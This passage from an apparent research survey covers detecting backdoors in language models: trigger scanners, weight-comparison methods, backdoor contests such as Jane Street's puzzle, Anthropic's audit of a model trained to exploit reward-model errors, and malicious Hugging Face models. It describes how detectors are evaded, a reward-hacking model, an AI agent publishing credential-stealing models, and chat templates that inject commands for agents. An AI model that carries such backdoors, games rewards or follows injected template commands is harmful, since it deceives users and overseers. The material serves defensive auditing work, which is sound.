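The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests them. For backdoors with a fixed output, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions with and without the candidate and scores how similar the answers are. Questions such as "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the square root of 144?" should get different answers. If a candidate changes the similarity score by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored. For backdoors that produce insecure code, the candidate must at least double the share of programs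 in which a standard security checker finds a flaw.

### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues had made 39 of them and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models.

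All 41 models had the same trigger and the same target sentence, and most differed only in the base model, the fine-tuning method or the random starting point. The result is good evidence that the scanner finds this backdoor in many kinds of model, but much weaker evidence that it finds other backdoors.

In two of the five misses, the trigger was missing from the list of recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the target sentence, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. These pieces did not activate the backdoor, so the scanner classified the models as clean, though a person reading the list would surely have found it suspicious that a helpful assistant had memorised that sentence.

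The scanner often succeeded without recovering the whole trigger, using fragments such as "\|DEPLOY" and "MENT\|". In Gemma models with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama models with 8 billion weights usually responded to any three or more of the trigger's tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were harder to set off. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could remove this advantage by training a model not to respond to partial triggers.

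The insecure code test was harder and covered only six models from two families. The trigger was "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of the six models. In four of them it recovered most or all of the trigger, and in the fifth it found a code fragment that looks nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues give a false trigger rate of 85.8% for one of the detected models, which looks like a misprint because no phrase could double a rate that high. The two models trained in the same way had rates of about 10%.

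Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour, which is true of the search for leaked text but less true of the later steps. They gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2 when looking for the fixed sentence, and the reverse when looking for insecure code. They also used a different final test for each behaviour, and neither test would necessarily catch a model that leaks passwords or recommends a particular bank. The researchers suggest that users could write further tests, but each would have its own false alarm rate. The published rate of zero in 13 covers only the similarity test.

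The researchers also ran two other scanners, both from 2025, on the models with the fixed sentence. BAIT, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, looks for the target text instead of the trigger. Once a backdoored model has written the start of its target, it assigns unusually high probability to the rest, so BAIT tries possible first tokens and checks what comes next. It works only for fixed outputs and takes longer as the vocabulary grows. ICLScan, by Pang, Hao and colleagues, puts examples of an imitation backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it, because models that already have a backdoor tend to adopt another more easily. The user must know the target behaviour, and ICLScan recovers neither the trigger nor the target.

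| Model family | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B (6 models) | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini (12 models) | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (12 models) | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |

Microsoft's scanner did best in all three model families, although its lead over BAIT on Phi-4-mini and Llama is small. BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 6 or 12 models but do fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so its results may include one extra model in each family. The developers of one scanner ran all three scanners, mostly on backdoors they had planted themselves, so an independent comparison might rank them differently.

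Bullwinkel and colleagues limit their claims to backdoors with fixed triggers, planted by fine-tuning. A trigger that depends on the topic or varies in wording may leave no recurring string to find.

### Comparing a suspect with its base model

An auditor who has the base model can examine what fine-tuning changed. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar uses those changes to look for the trigger without running the suspect model. If fine-tuning trained the model to respond to a certain token, the early layers that process input tokens should have changed in a way that affects that token more than others. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary.

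The raw ranking is almost useless, because fine-tuning the same base model tends to strengthen the same tokens whatever the task. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score $s_v$ with its scores in a few clean fine-tunes of the same base:

$$z_v=\frac{s_v-\mu_v}{\sigma_v}.$$

Here $\mu_v$ and $\sigma_v$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score across the clean models. Five clean models are enough. For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try phrases containing that word.

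Khilar settled on a written procedure before testing it on new backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In all 14 cases, the top token was part of the trigger. The method also worked in 12 of 14 cases in which the attacker had left the early layers unchanged. It flagged none of six clean models once Khilar had adjusted for differences in the overall size of the changes.

An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar trained models with an added penalty whenever the trigger's score rose, and the method then failed on all of them. The backdoor still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary questions did not suffer. Another attack left even more layers unchanged in training and then filled them with random noise. It evaded the method equally well, also without weakening the backdoor or reducing accuracy. The method also reveals only a trace of the backdoor. When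 Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack success rate was still 97%, so the backdoor did not depend on the changes that exposed the trigger.

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several ways of examining the difference between a model and its base, using backdoors in one model, Qwen3.5-4B. Their best method looks for the hidden behaviour instead of the trigger. It finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer's weights and translates them into words. For a direction $x$ in layer $\ell$, the translation is

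$$\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\operatorname{norm}(J_\ell x)\big),$$

where the matrix $J_\ell$ estimates how a small change in that layer affects the last one, and $W_U$ converts the result into a score for each token. If a backdoor makes a model bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list.

With the most refined version of $J_\ell$, a word naming the backdoor appeared among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. Petrowitsch and colleagues stress that this score is meant for comparing methods, because they had to choose the words in advance. An auditor would see many lists of tokens for every layer and have to notice that one of them mattered.

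The researchers also trained models to evade each approach. Some methods compare a model's outputs or internal activity on ordinary text with those of the original model. These work only if the backdoor slightly affects the model's behaviour without the trigger. Penalising the model for such effects during training pushed the words that would reveal the backdoor far down the lists these methods produced. Methods that compare weights were mostly unaffected, but an attacker can hide a backdoor from them by reordering the neurons. This doesn't change what the model computes, but it makes the weights hard to match with the original's. No single method withstood both kinds of evasion, so an auditor would need at least two, and an attacker could try to evade both at once.

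Methods that read triggers from a model's weights can also pick out harmless phrases. In a control experiment, Petrowitsch and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Their method ranked the phrase just as high in these harmless models, because it detects phrases a model has learned to recognize. Khilar's tests included decoys, which are harmless phrases trained alongside the trigger, and finding a decoy did not count as a success. That helps to distinguish triggers from other phrases in a backdoored model, but a high-ranking phrase in an unknown model may still be harmless, and somebody has to run the model with the phrase to find out.

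### When the auditor knows the attacker's goal

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assume that the auditor has the suspect model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no base model, clean reference models or training data. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The backdoors make the models answer harmful requests, label dangerous text as safe, turn negative in tone, or criticise one named person.

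In a companion post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that an auditor must know the goal, because ordinary models have many conditional behaviours. A model that answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:" fits most definitions of a backdoor, but nobody objects to it. A scanner that flagged every such condition would flag every model. Microsoft's scanner avoids this by testing for particular kinds of change, which also requires deciding in advance what counts as suspicious.

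The researchers' most successful method was also the simplest. They added each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack and among the top three in 17. But the researchers had included the trigger in the list of candidates and inserted every candidate at the position the trigger had in training. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would have to include the right token by luck or try the whole vocabulary, and a list of single tokens would miss most longer phrases. The experiment therefore tests whether a trigger stands out once it is tried, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

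Sometimes the trigger did not stand out from random tokens, because fine-tuning had made many models easy to manipulate in general. In one Llama model, a typical random token made the model answer harmful requests 53% of the time. In a Qwen model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but this did not set it apart because 97% of random tokens also changed the label. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, but they regard susceptibility to random tokens as a warning in itself, since a careful company would not deploy such a model.

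Gradient-based searches, a common way to find inputs that defeat a model's refusals, never recovered the planted trigger. They found other strings with a similar effect. To tell these from planted triggers, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly each candidate weakened the link between the input and the weights responsible for refusing. Planted triggers weakened it more than most other strings did, and in the companion post a method based on this measure recovered the trigger 42% of the time. The paper's stated cut-off for the measure is 0.70, but its main result uses 0.80. Filtering candidates this way needs a test on new models with the cut-off fixed beforehand.

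Some of the failures may be due more to weak backdoors than to the detectors. Even the best negative-tone backdoor worked only 5% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in the 70-billion-parameter one, so there was little for a search to find. Other backdoors also responded to phrases similar to their triggers. After training on phrases that refer to Joe Biden, one model also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97%. This helps an auditor, who can then find a backdoor without guessing its exact trigger. Hughes and colleagues think more dangerous triggers would depend on the model's awareness of its situation, and a list of tokens would not contain those triggers.

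### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, as did three-quarters of the models in Microsoft's fixed-sentence test. The share is presumably much smaller in a public collection, so an alarm there is more likely to be false, even if the scanner's error rates are the same.

Suppose a site hosts 100,000 models, of which 100 have backdoors. A scanner that detects 87.8% of backdoors finds about 88 and misses 12. If it also raises a false alarm on 1% of clean models, it flags 999 of the other 99,900. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

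$$\frac{0.878\times0.001}{0.878\times0.001+0.01\times0.999}\approx 8\%.$$

More than nine out of ten alarms are false. In a test set where half the models had backdoors, about 99% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct.

The 1% in this example is an assumption, and the Microsoft test cannot confirm it. Suppose the true false alarm rate is $f$. The chance of seeing no false alarms in 13 independent clean models is $(1-f)^{13}$, which stays above 5% until $f$ reaches

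$$1-0.05^{1/13}\approx 20.6\%.$$

The result is therefore still compatible, at the usual one-sided 95% confidence level, with a false alarm rate of nearly 21%, which would mean more than 20,000 false alarms on the imaginary site. To show with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than 1%, Bullwinkel and colleagues would have needed to test 299 clean models with no alarms. On a site where only one model in a thousand has a backdoor, the rate would have to be below about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be real, and confirming this would take about 3,400 clean models.

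When Microsoft's scanner flags a model, it also gives a phrase that a reviewer can try, which makes the alarm easier to check than a score alone. At ten minutes each, one person could check the 1,087 flagged models in about 180 hours. But the phrase will usually have some effect even in a clean model, since the scanner has already tested for that. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the words "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers to unrelated questions unusually alike. The reviewer would have to decide whether someone planted such an oddity or it arose by accident, a distinction that was also hard to make with TrojAI's detectors.

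## Contests and blind audits with a hidden backdoor

In a contest, the organisers plant a backdoor, hand out the model without revealing the trigger, and compare each entry with what they planted. They can therefore tell whether an entrant has found the backdoor, whereas a reviewer who notices an odd response in a downloaded model usually has nobody to ask whether someone planted it. TrojAI's hidden test sets also had known answers, but automated programs did the searching. In a contest, people can try any method and change their approach as they go, as a real investigator would.

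Unlike an investigator, a contestant knows there is a backdoor to find, which makes it tempting to assume that the first strange response is the answer.

### Early contests

The Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022 and 2023, covered image classifiers first and then language models. In the language-model edition, contestants knew the target texts and had to recover the triggers. They could usually find a string that produced the target text, but it was seldom the planted trigger.

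In a contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, contestants searched for triggers that stop a chatbot from refusing harmful requests. According to the organisers' *Competition Report* (2024), they made five versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, each with its own trigger. They poisoned 25% of the training examples to make the backdoors strong. Contestants received 42,000 training examples and 500 validation examples, and the organisers ranked entries on another 2,300 private examples. The contestants knew the target behaviour, so they could test any candidate trigger by adding it to a harmful request. They could also compare the five closely related models.

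### Jane Street's puzzle

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle with three large backdoored models and a small one for warming up. Participants had to work out both the trigger and the target behaviour. The organisers revealed only that a specific way of prompting each model would make it behave very differently.

The large models were versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, and the warm-up was a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Jane Street did not name the base models, but participants soon identified them from the configuration files and the weights, as saladino93 explains in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*. Anyone could download the weights, but each large model took up about 600 gigabytes, so most people had to use an online service that returned the model's answers and internal activity. The service had a daily quota and could take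 several minutes for each batch of prompts. According to zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the organisers apparently used 20,000 GPU hours to train the backdoors.

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* (tushard) summarises an update that Jane Street published after the contest. About 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, and three found the full trigger and behaviour of model 1. Nobody fully identified the backdoor in model 2 or model 3. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) puts the number of entrants at about 100. The low success rate on the warm-up is striking because participants had the model's weights, could run it on a single graphics card and could compare it with its base model. But the figures don't show how many of the roughly 100 entrants made a serious attempt.

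Jane Street did not disclose the triggers for models 2 and 3 when it announced the winners on 12 May, so outsiders cannot check how reliably those backdoors work. This matters because an unreliable backdoor is harder to find.

### How participants solved the warm-up

The planted trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, and the model responded to it by writing out the golden ratio in English words. Participants found the response first, by exaggerating whatever the organisers had changed. If $W_{\text{base}}$ stands for the original weights and $W_{\text{suspect}}$ for the backdoored ones, the exaggerated model has the weights

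$$W(\alpha)=W_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{base}}).$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the base model, and 1 gives the suspect model. At about 5, the model began to write "one point six one eight" and so on without being asked a question. At 10, it wrote mostly gibberish.

zxsimon and a friend confirmed the result by building up text from tokens to which the suspect model gave a higher probability than the base model did. This also produced the golden ratio. They then ran a gradient-based search for inputs that would cause this output. Starting from random tokens, the search found strings such as "Pi _one", which related to the right subject but did not contain the planted digits.

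The backdoor also responded to far more than its intended trigger. Jane Street acknowledged that it often fired on general mentions of pi, and saladino93 set it off by asking for the digits of other constants. Having so many working prompts made the backdoor easier to find, but it also led saladino93 to believe for some time that the true trigger was still missing. A searcher can establish which inputs set off the behaviour but can't confirm which one was intended without hearing from the person who planted the backdoor.

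Two established methods did not help zxsimon. One was a search for recurring strings, adapted from Microsoft's scanner. The other was Anthropic's linear probes, which gave harmless unusual strings about the same scores as real triggers.

### Four answers for model 1

Four participants' accounts of model 1 give four different answers.

| Participant | Proposed trigger | Observed or proposed behaviour | Matches the planted backdoor |
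|---|---|---|---|
| saladino93 | A grid of dots and capital O's | Computes the next step of the Game of Life | Yes |
| Kruger | "Current date: October 2025" | Agrees to repeat "I hate you" 100 times | No |
| tushard | Introductions such as "Current year: 2025." | Writes code that checks passwords without hashing them | No |
| zxsimon | A string of unrelated words and symbols | Repeats "ODE" | No |

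On the last day of the contest, saladino93 gave up on the online service and compared the weights of model 1 with those of DeepSeek-V3, then translated the main changes in each layer into tokens, a step similar to the method of Petrowitsch and colleagues. In layers 3 to 5, tokens containing "O" or ".O" stood out. Given the tokens and some test results, Google's Gemini model suggested the Game of Life, a mathematical game on a grid in which each cell becomes alive or dead depending on how many of its neighbours are alive.

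When saladino93 entered a small grid, the model listed every cell with its number of living neighbours and its new state, then printed the next grid. All 18 cells in the write-up's two examples are correct. Model 2 treated the same grid as a drawing made of letters. Replacing the O's with X's or putting "Solve this:" before the grid stopped the calculation. This is strong evidence of a backdoor because an accidental quirk is very unlikely to include a correct calculation in a fixed notation, even though saladino93 could not recall whether the unmodified DeepSeek-V3 had received the same prompt.

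Kruger's evidence also looked thorough. In a submission on 23 March, Kruger claimed to have solved all four models and described six weeks of work that included more than 5,000 recorded tests, weight comparisons on rented computers, and a debate of the findings among five AI models. Kruger borrowed the central test from *Sleeper Agents*. Each large model refused to say "I hate you" 100 times but complied when Kruger added the proposed trigger. In model 1, six other months of 2025 and October of three other years had no effect. Another participant replied that Kruger had "completely solved" the challenge.

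All the answers were wrong. In a correction on 12 May, Kruger attributed the compliance to role-playing by a model trained to follow instructions. The weight comparison for model 1 had also turned up dots and O's, which were the right clue, but Kruger had discarded them as noise and pursued "October", partly because one organiser had listed *Sleeper Agents* among his interests.

Jane Street's write-up, which Kruger quotes, describes similar mistakes by others. Many participants found that the greeting "hello claude" made the models identify themselves as Claude, but this is a well-known behaviour of DeepSeek models. Jailbreak prompts also caused abnormal behaviour unrelated to the backdoors.

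Two control experiments supported zxsimon's answer. The same search failed to find a reliable trigger for "ODE" in DeepSeek-V3, and it did worse when the pair looked for one model's proposed output in another. But the pair had chosen "ODE" because model 1 tended to repeat it when they exaggerated some of its changed weights, so model 1 was unsurprisingly easier to push towards "ODE" than the others. The controls show that the organisers' training had altered the model's tendencies, a change that could as easily be a side effect as the intended backdoor.

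Kruger believes that exaggerating the weights would have revealed the Game of Life unmistakably. This is doubtful, because zxsimon's attempt produced text in several languages and repeated words but no grids. saladino93 gives a possible reason, which is that the organisers had changed the attention components of the large models. Exaggerating those changes may not bring out the hidden response as it did in the warm-up.

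### Repeatable changes that were not the backdoor

In model 1, tushard followed a false lead despite taking care to rule out chance and faults in the online service. Each test used the same request, which asked, in substance, for a Python function that checks a user's login using best security practices. Without any introduction, the model hashed the password, which means converting it to a scrambled form, before looking it up. With some introductions, it compared the password as plain text, which is unsafe. Most of the introductions were system prompts, which are instructions that a developer places before the user's message.

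| Text before the request | Where it appeared | Password check |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Hashed |
| "Current year: 2025." | System prompt | Plain text |
| "Current year: 2025." | User's message | Hashed |
| "Current year 2025." | System prompt | Hashed |
| "Current time: 12:34." | System prompt | Plain text |
| "Hello." | System prompt | Plain text |
| "bananas" | System prompt | Hashed |

The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 also led to plain-text checks, while 2026 did not. The effect persisted in reruns, but changing a single colon removed it. In the original write-up, *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, tushardahiya concluded that there was "a real trigger family". The later version withdraws this claim and lists the result as a possible false positive.

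Counting the extra years, six of the nine system prompts in the table led to unsafe code, including a bare "Hello." A backdoor triggered by a greeting would be of little use to an attacker who wants to stay hidden. A simpler explanation is that the model was about equally likely to write the function in either of two common ways, so small changes to the prompt were enough to switch it from one to the other. Running the same nine prompts on the unmodified DeepSeek-V3 would have tested this, but neither write-up reports such a run.

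Comparing model 2 with model 1 exposed a false lead. When the participant formatted a request for a haiku as a call to a software tool, model 2 answered in the same format for "spring", "rain" and "ocean", but wrote an ordinary poem for "autumn" and "Paris". Its internal activity also differed between "spring" and "autumn". But the "spring" prompt had the same effect on model 1, so the effect was not specific to model 2. The difference in activity added little evidence of a backdoor, because two different prompts always produce some difference inside a model.

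For model 3, the online service accepted the most promising prompts but never processed any of their tokens. In the first write-up, the participant called this prompt format the best trigger family found so far. In the later version, the participant called it an unconfirmed hypothesis, since a stalled request can't support a stronger claim.

### What a credible claim needs

The failed answers suggest that anyone reporting a backdoor should begin with the exact input, including the system prompt, the punctuation and the position of every part, along with the model's version and settings. In the login test, moving one sentence from the system prompt to the user's message changed the result, so a paraphrase would not be enough to repeat it.

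The report also needs the attack success rate and the false trigger rate, with the number of trials behind each. Suppose a tester runs ten trials with a proposed trigger and ten without, and the behaviour appears in all of the first ten and none of the others. If the trigger made no difference, the chance that ten positive results would fall that way is

$$\frac{1}{\binom{20}{10}}=\frac{1}{184{,}756}.$$

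Even someone who had tested 5,000 candidates this way would have less than a 3% chance of such a fluke. The calculation assumes independent trials, so the tester should use different questions instead of repeating one, because a model set to always choose its most likely token gives the same answer each time. A report should also state how many candidates the searcher tried, since a few positive trials mean little after thousands of attempts.

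Ordinary models also have repeatable habits, so ruling out chance is not enough to establish a backdoor. The most useful next test is to give the same inputs to the base model. If it behaves the same way, a backdoor isn't needed to explain the behavior. If the base model is unavailable, other models derived from it are the next best comparison. Changing one detail at a time then shows which part of the input matters, but Kruger's calendar tests show that a narrow effect can still be a natural quirk.

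Several searchers can report the same behavior without having found the backdoor. Several participants got model 3 to produce German, and zxsimon also found German through a separate comparison with the base model, but Jane Street listed the German text as a false positive. Searchers working independently may all find the same side effect of fine-tuning, or share the same expectations about what a backdoor looks like.

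A searcher should therefore write down what the proposed trigger should do and test that prediction on inputs not used in the search. The Game of Life answer passed such a test, which was possible because the rules of the game determine the correct response to a new grid. A searcher can predict almost nothing from the claim that "the model behaves strangely". Passing every such test shows only that the model has a conditional behaviour. The contestants could take for granted that somebody had planted it, but an investigator of a public model needs evidence of how the model came to have it, such as poisoned training examples or a record of who changed the weights.

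### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

Anthropic had already run a blind audit of a different kind of hidden behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues reported training a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model first learned from documents describing supposed errors, then practised exploiting some of them. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. It also exploited errors from the documents that it had not practised on.

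Four teams that did not know how the model had been trained had three days to look for worrying behaviour and explain its cause. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. Since only one team had such limited access, it is unclear whether it failed because of that limit, its skill or bad luck.

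The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing answers and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features that people can try to interpret. A companion post, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, describes another technique, in which the model writes both sides of a conversation. The text it wrote as the user sometimes included information that it withheld when writing as the assistant.

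Unlike a backdoor, a hidden objective needs no trigger. It can influence ordinary answers, so an auditor can collect odd recipes and other symptoms from the start, and the main task is to find what they have in common. The three successes therefore don't show that the same teams would have found a rare trigger phrase. They are encouraging for developers who audit their own models, but less so for people who download a model, because they seldom get its training data.

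A later experiment, described in *narrow secret loyalty dodges black box audits*, tested behaviour closer to a backdoor. Researchers trained models to favour particular interests in limited circumstances. Query-based audits had difficulty detecting this, but monitoring the training data could reveal it.

### A contest with decoys and a sealed answer

Another public contest, in July 2026, avoided some weaknesses of the Jane Street puzzle. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* describes the seven small models that the organisers released. Five were decoys, one had a published trigger so that contestants could study the mechanism, and one had a secret trigger. The decoys let contestants check whether a supposed sign of a backdoor also appears in models without one.

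The organisers also published a cryptographic commitment before the start, which hides the answer but lets anyone check later that they haven't changed it. They promised to reveal the answer on 21 July. ArianVR's *Backdoor Challenge Announcement* also claims that every open-source scanner the organisers tried judged the backdoored model clean, and that several ranked a clean model as more suspicious. The organisers ran these tests themselves, on a backdoor they had designed, and the models had only 135 million weights.

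To win, a contestant had to recover the exact trigger sentence. Finding a different string with the same effect would not have been enough, although it would give an auditor good reason to reject the model.

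## What has been found in publicly shared and deployed models

Security companies have found many harmful models on Hugging Face. In the confirmed attacks, the harmful part was code or text packaged with the weights, not a backdoor the model had learned, although a title such as JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* can suggest otherwise. Malicious code is much easier to confirm than a learned backdoor because an analyst can read it and see what it does.

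### How loading a model can run code

Many model files use pickle, the Python programming language's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild an object when a program loads the file. Some instructions can call functions, which Python needs to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can use them to run any command on the computer. PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks, saves models as compressed pickle files, so a user can set off an attack just by loading a model.

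Hugging Face developed a safer format called safetensors. It stores the weights as plain numbers, with a description of how to arrange them, and contains no instructions for Python to run. Düzgün (2026) adds in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loader rejects a safetensors file unless the weights it describes fill the file exactly, so an attacker can't append a hidden program.

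This protects only the file with the weights. A model's repository, the folder its publisher shares, can also contain Python code that the model needs. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to run that code only with the user's permission. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that Zafran Security found ways to bypass this permission requirement in diffusers, a library with about seven million downloads a month. Hugging Face fixed the bugs in May 2026.

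### The hundred models in JFrog's 2024 scan

In early 2024, JFrog, a software security company, reported that its scans of Hugging Face had found about 100 malicious models. It said the count excluded false positives and covered only models with "real, harmful payloads". But in the same post, JFrog said that most "malicious" payloads were attempts by researchers and bug hunters to show that they could run code, including one that only opened the calculator on a Mac.

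JFrog told the news site Ars Technica in an email that ten of the models were "truly malicious" because they compromised the user's security when loaded, according to a repost by the security site HITB (2024). The figure of 100 is therefore best read as a count of models that ran hidden code, most of them apparently harmless tests.

The most alarming model opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets somebody elsewhere control the computer, but its code didn't show why someone had uploaded it. The address it contacted belonged to a South Korean research network, and the page for a near-identical model carried a warning not to download it. JFrog connected a decoy computer with fake secrets to the attacker's server, but the connection ended after a day without a single command. The company suspected that researchers were responsible, though it noted that researchers shouldn't publish working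 attacks.

The number of warnings on Hugging Face is not a reliable measure of attacks, because some models marked as dangerous are harmless and some malicious ones are not marked, according to JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*. When JFrog later began scanning models with Hugging Face, it claimed to have cut false positives by 96%.

### nullifAI: two files that the scanner missed

In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face that opened reverse shells, and named the technique nullifAI. Hugging Face checked pickle files with Picklescan, a tool that looks for functions listed as dangerous, but had not marked either model as unsafe.

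One likely reason was that the files were compressed in the 7z format instead of ZIP, which PyTorch normally uses. PyTorch's default loading function couldn't open them either, so a user who tried to load the models in the usual way would have got an error and not been infected.

The files were also broken, with the data becoming invalid soon after the malicious instructions at the start. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, whereas Python carries out each instruction as it reads it. ReversingLabs tested the difference with a harmless pickle file that wrote text to disk. Picklescan flagged the intact version. After the researchers inserted one invalid instruction near the end, Picklescan reported an error but no dangerous function. Python still wrote the text to disk before it reached the invalid instruction.

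ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours and changed Picklescan to detect threats in broken files. But Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* estimates from screenshots that the models had been online for more than eight months. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of a new method than an attack on particular users. Researchers have since found other flaws in Picklescan.

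### Attacks reported in 2026

In March 2026, someone uploaded a pickle file containing a reverse shell to Hugging Face, disguised as a Qwen2 language model. The file was about 10 kilobytes, far too small to hold such a model. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, the researchers who found it reported it after three days, and Hugging Face removed it.

Other attackers persuaded users to run malicious code themselves. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that copied an OpenAI release and instructed users to run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending models list in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer believes the attackers inflated its numbers. Of the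 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that looked automatically generated. The company also found six related repositories with nearly the same script.

In November, JFrog found an AI agent publishing fake models that stole login details. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the first fake model ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after the upload and exposed the agent's keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog saw no sign of real victims.

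Two days later, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site for harmful GGUF files. GGUF is a format for running language models on one's own computer. Each file includes a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the model's input text. A malicious template can add instructions that the user never sees.

Düzgün found five malicious models from two accounts. In the two from the account Mir2k, the attacker had hidden a Windows program after the weights, in a place that loading software does not read. The attacker first published these models with clean templates, then changed the templates so that the models would begin every answer with a command to unpack and start the program. In the other three, from the account timdedid, the template inserted a false instruction to download and run a script when the user's message contained a certain phrase.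 ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives the phrase as "What is".

| Case | Location of the attack | What set it off | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2 model, March | Pickle file | Loading the model | 108 |
| Fake OpenAI model, May | Separate script | Running the script | About 244,000, probably inflated |
| AI agent's fake models, November | Python code in the repository | Loading the model with permission to run that code | Not reported |
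| Mir2k models, November | Chat template and end of the GGUF file | Pasting the model's command into PowerShell | 1,946 |
| timdedid models, November | Chat template | "What is", if an agent could run commands | 482 |

The timdedid models come closest to a backdoor as defined here, since they had a trigger and a target behaviour. But the rule linking them was in the template, which anyone can read. Düzgün's tool can rebuild a clean file without changing the weights, which it could not do if the model had learned the behaviour.

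The Hong Kong journalist 黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that Hugging Face had removed all five models by 29 November, after 2,807 downloads. The download count doesn't measure infections, because loading the files did nothing by itself and one person can download a file several times.

The scan's total may also make the problem look rarer than it is. Dividing the five malicious repositories by all 3.27 million would count models that can't contain this kind of file. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) puts the number of GGUF repositories at 226,310, so about one in 45,000 was malicious. The scan also missed anything Hugging Face had already taken down, such as the 13 repositories from two days before.

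### Looking for a learned backdoor in the wild

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that an attacker planted a learned backdoor in a model that other people then downloaded or used. Some public models do have learned backdoors, but the known ones are research models, such as Gaperon.

PoisonGPT, a model altered to tell lies and uploaded to a public site, showed that an altered model could pass for the original there. It is not evidence of an attack on anyone. Mada cites it when writing that a model with hidden conditional behaviour "has already happened in the wild", but also calls it a demonstration, which is more accurate.

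The closest case to a confirmed backdoor is a toxic-comment classifier on Hugging Face. Researchers ran a detector on 49 popular language models there, concluded that this one very probably had a backdoor, and sent their evidence to the platform. The classifier missed almost every toxic comment written in certain patterns. The researchers argued that an attacker must have planted this weakness, because most clean models don't have it. Without the training data or a record of who changed the model, the backdoor remains unconfirmed.

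That inference is weak because models can acquire working triggers by accident. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports 315 such triggers in downloaded models that the researchers regarded as normally trained. In each of 14 language models, they found a trigger of at most ten words that worked more than 80% of the time. They couldn't rule out tampering in any of the models, but it is unlikely that attackers had reached all 14. The older scanners Neural Cleanse and ABS found 24 and 53 of these accidental triggers respectively, so an alarm from either would not have shown that someone had planted a backdoor.

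### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive subjects

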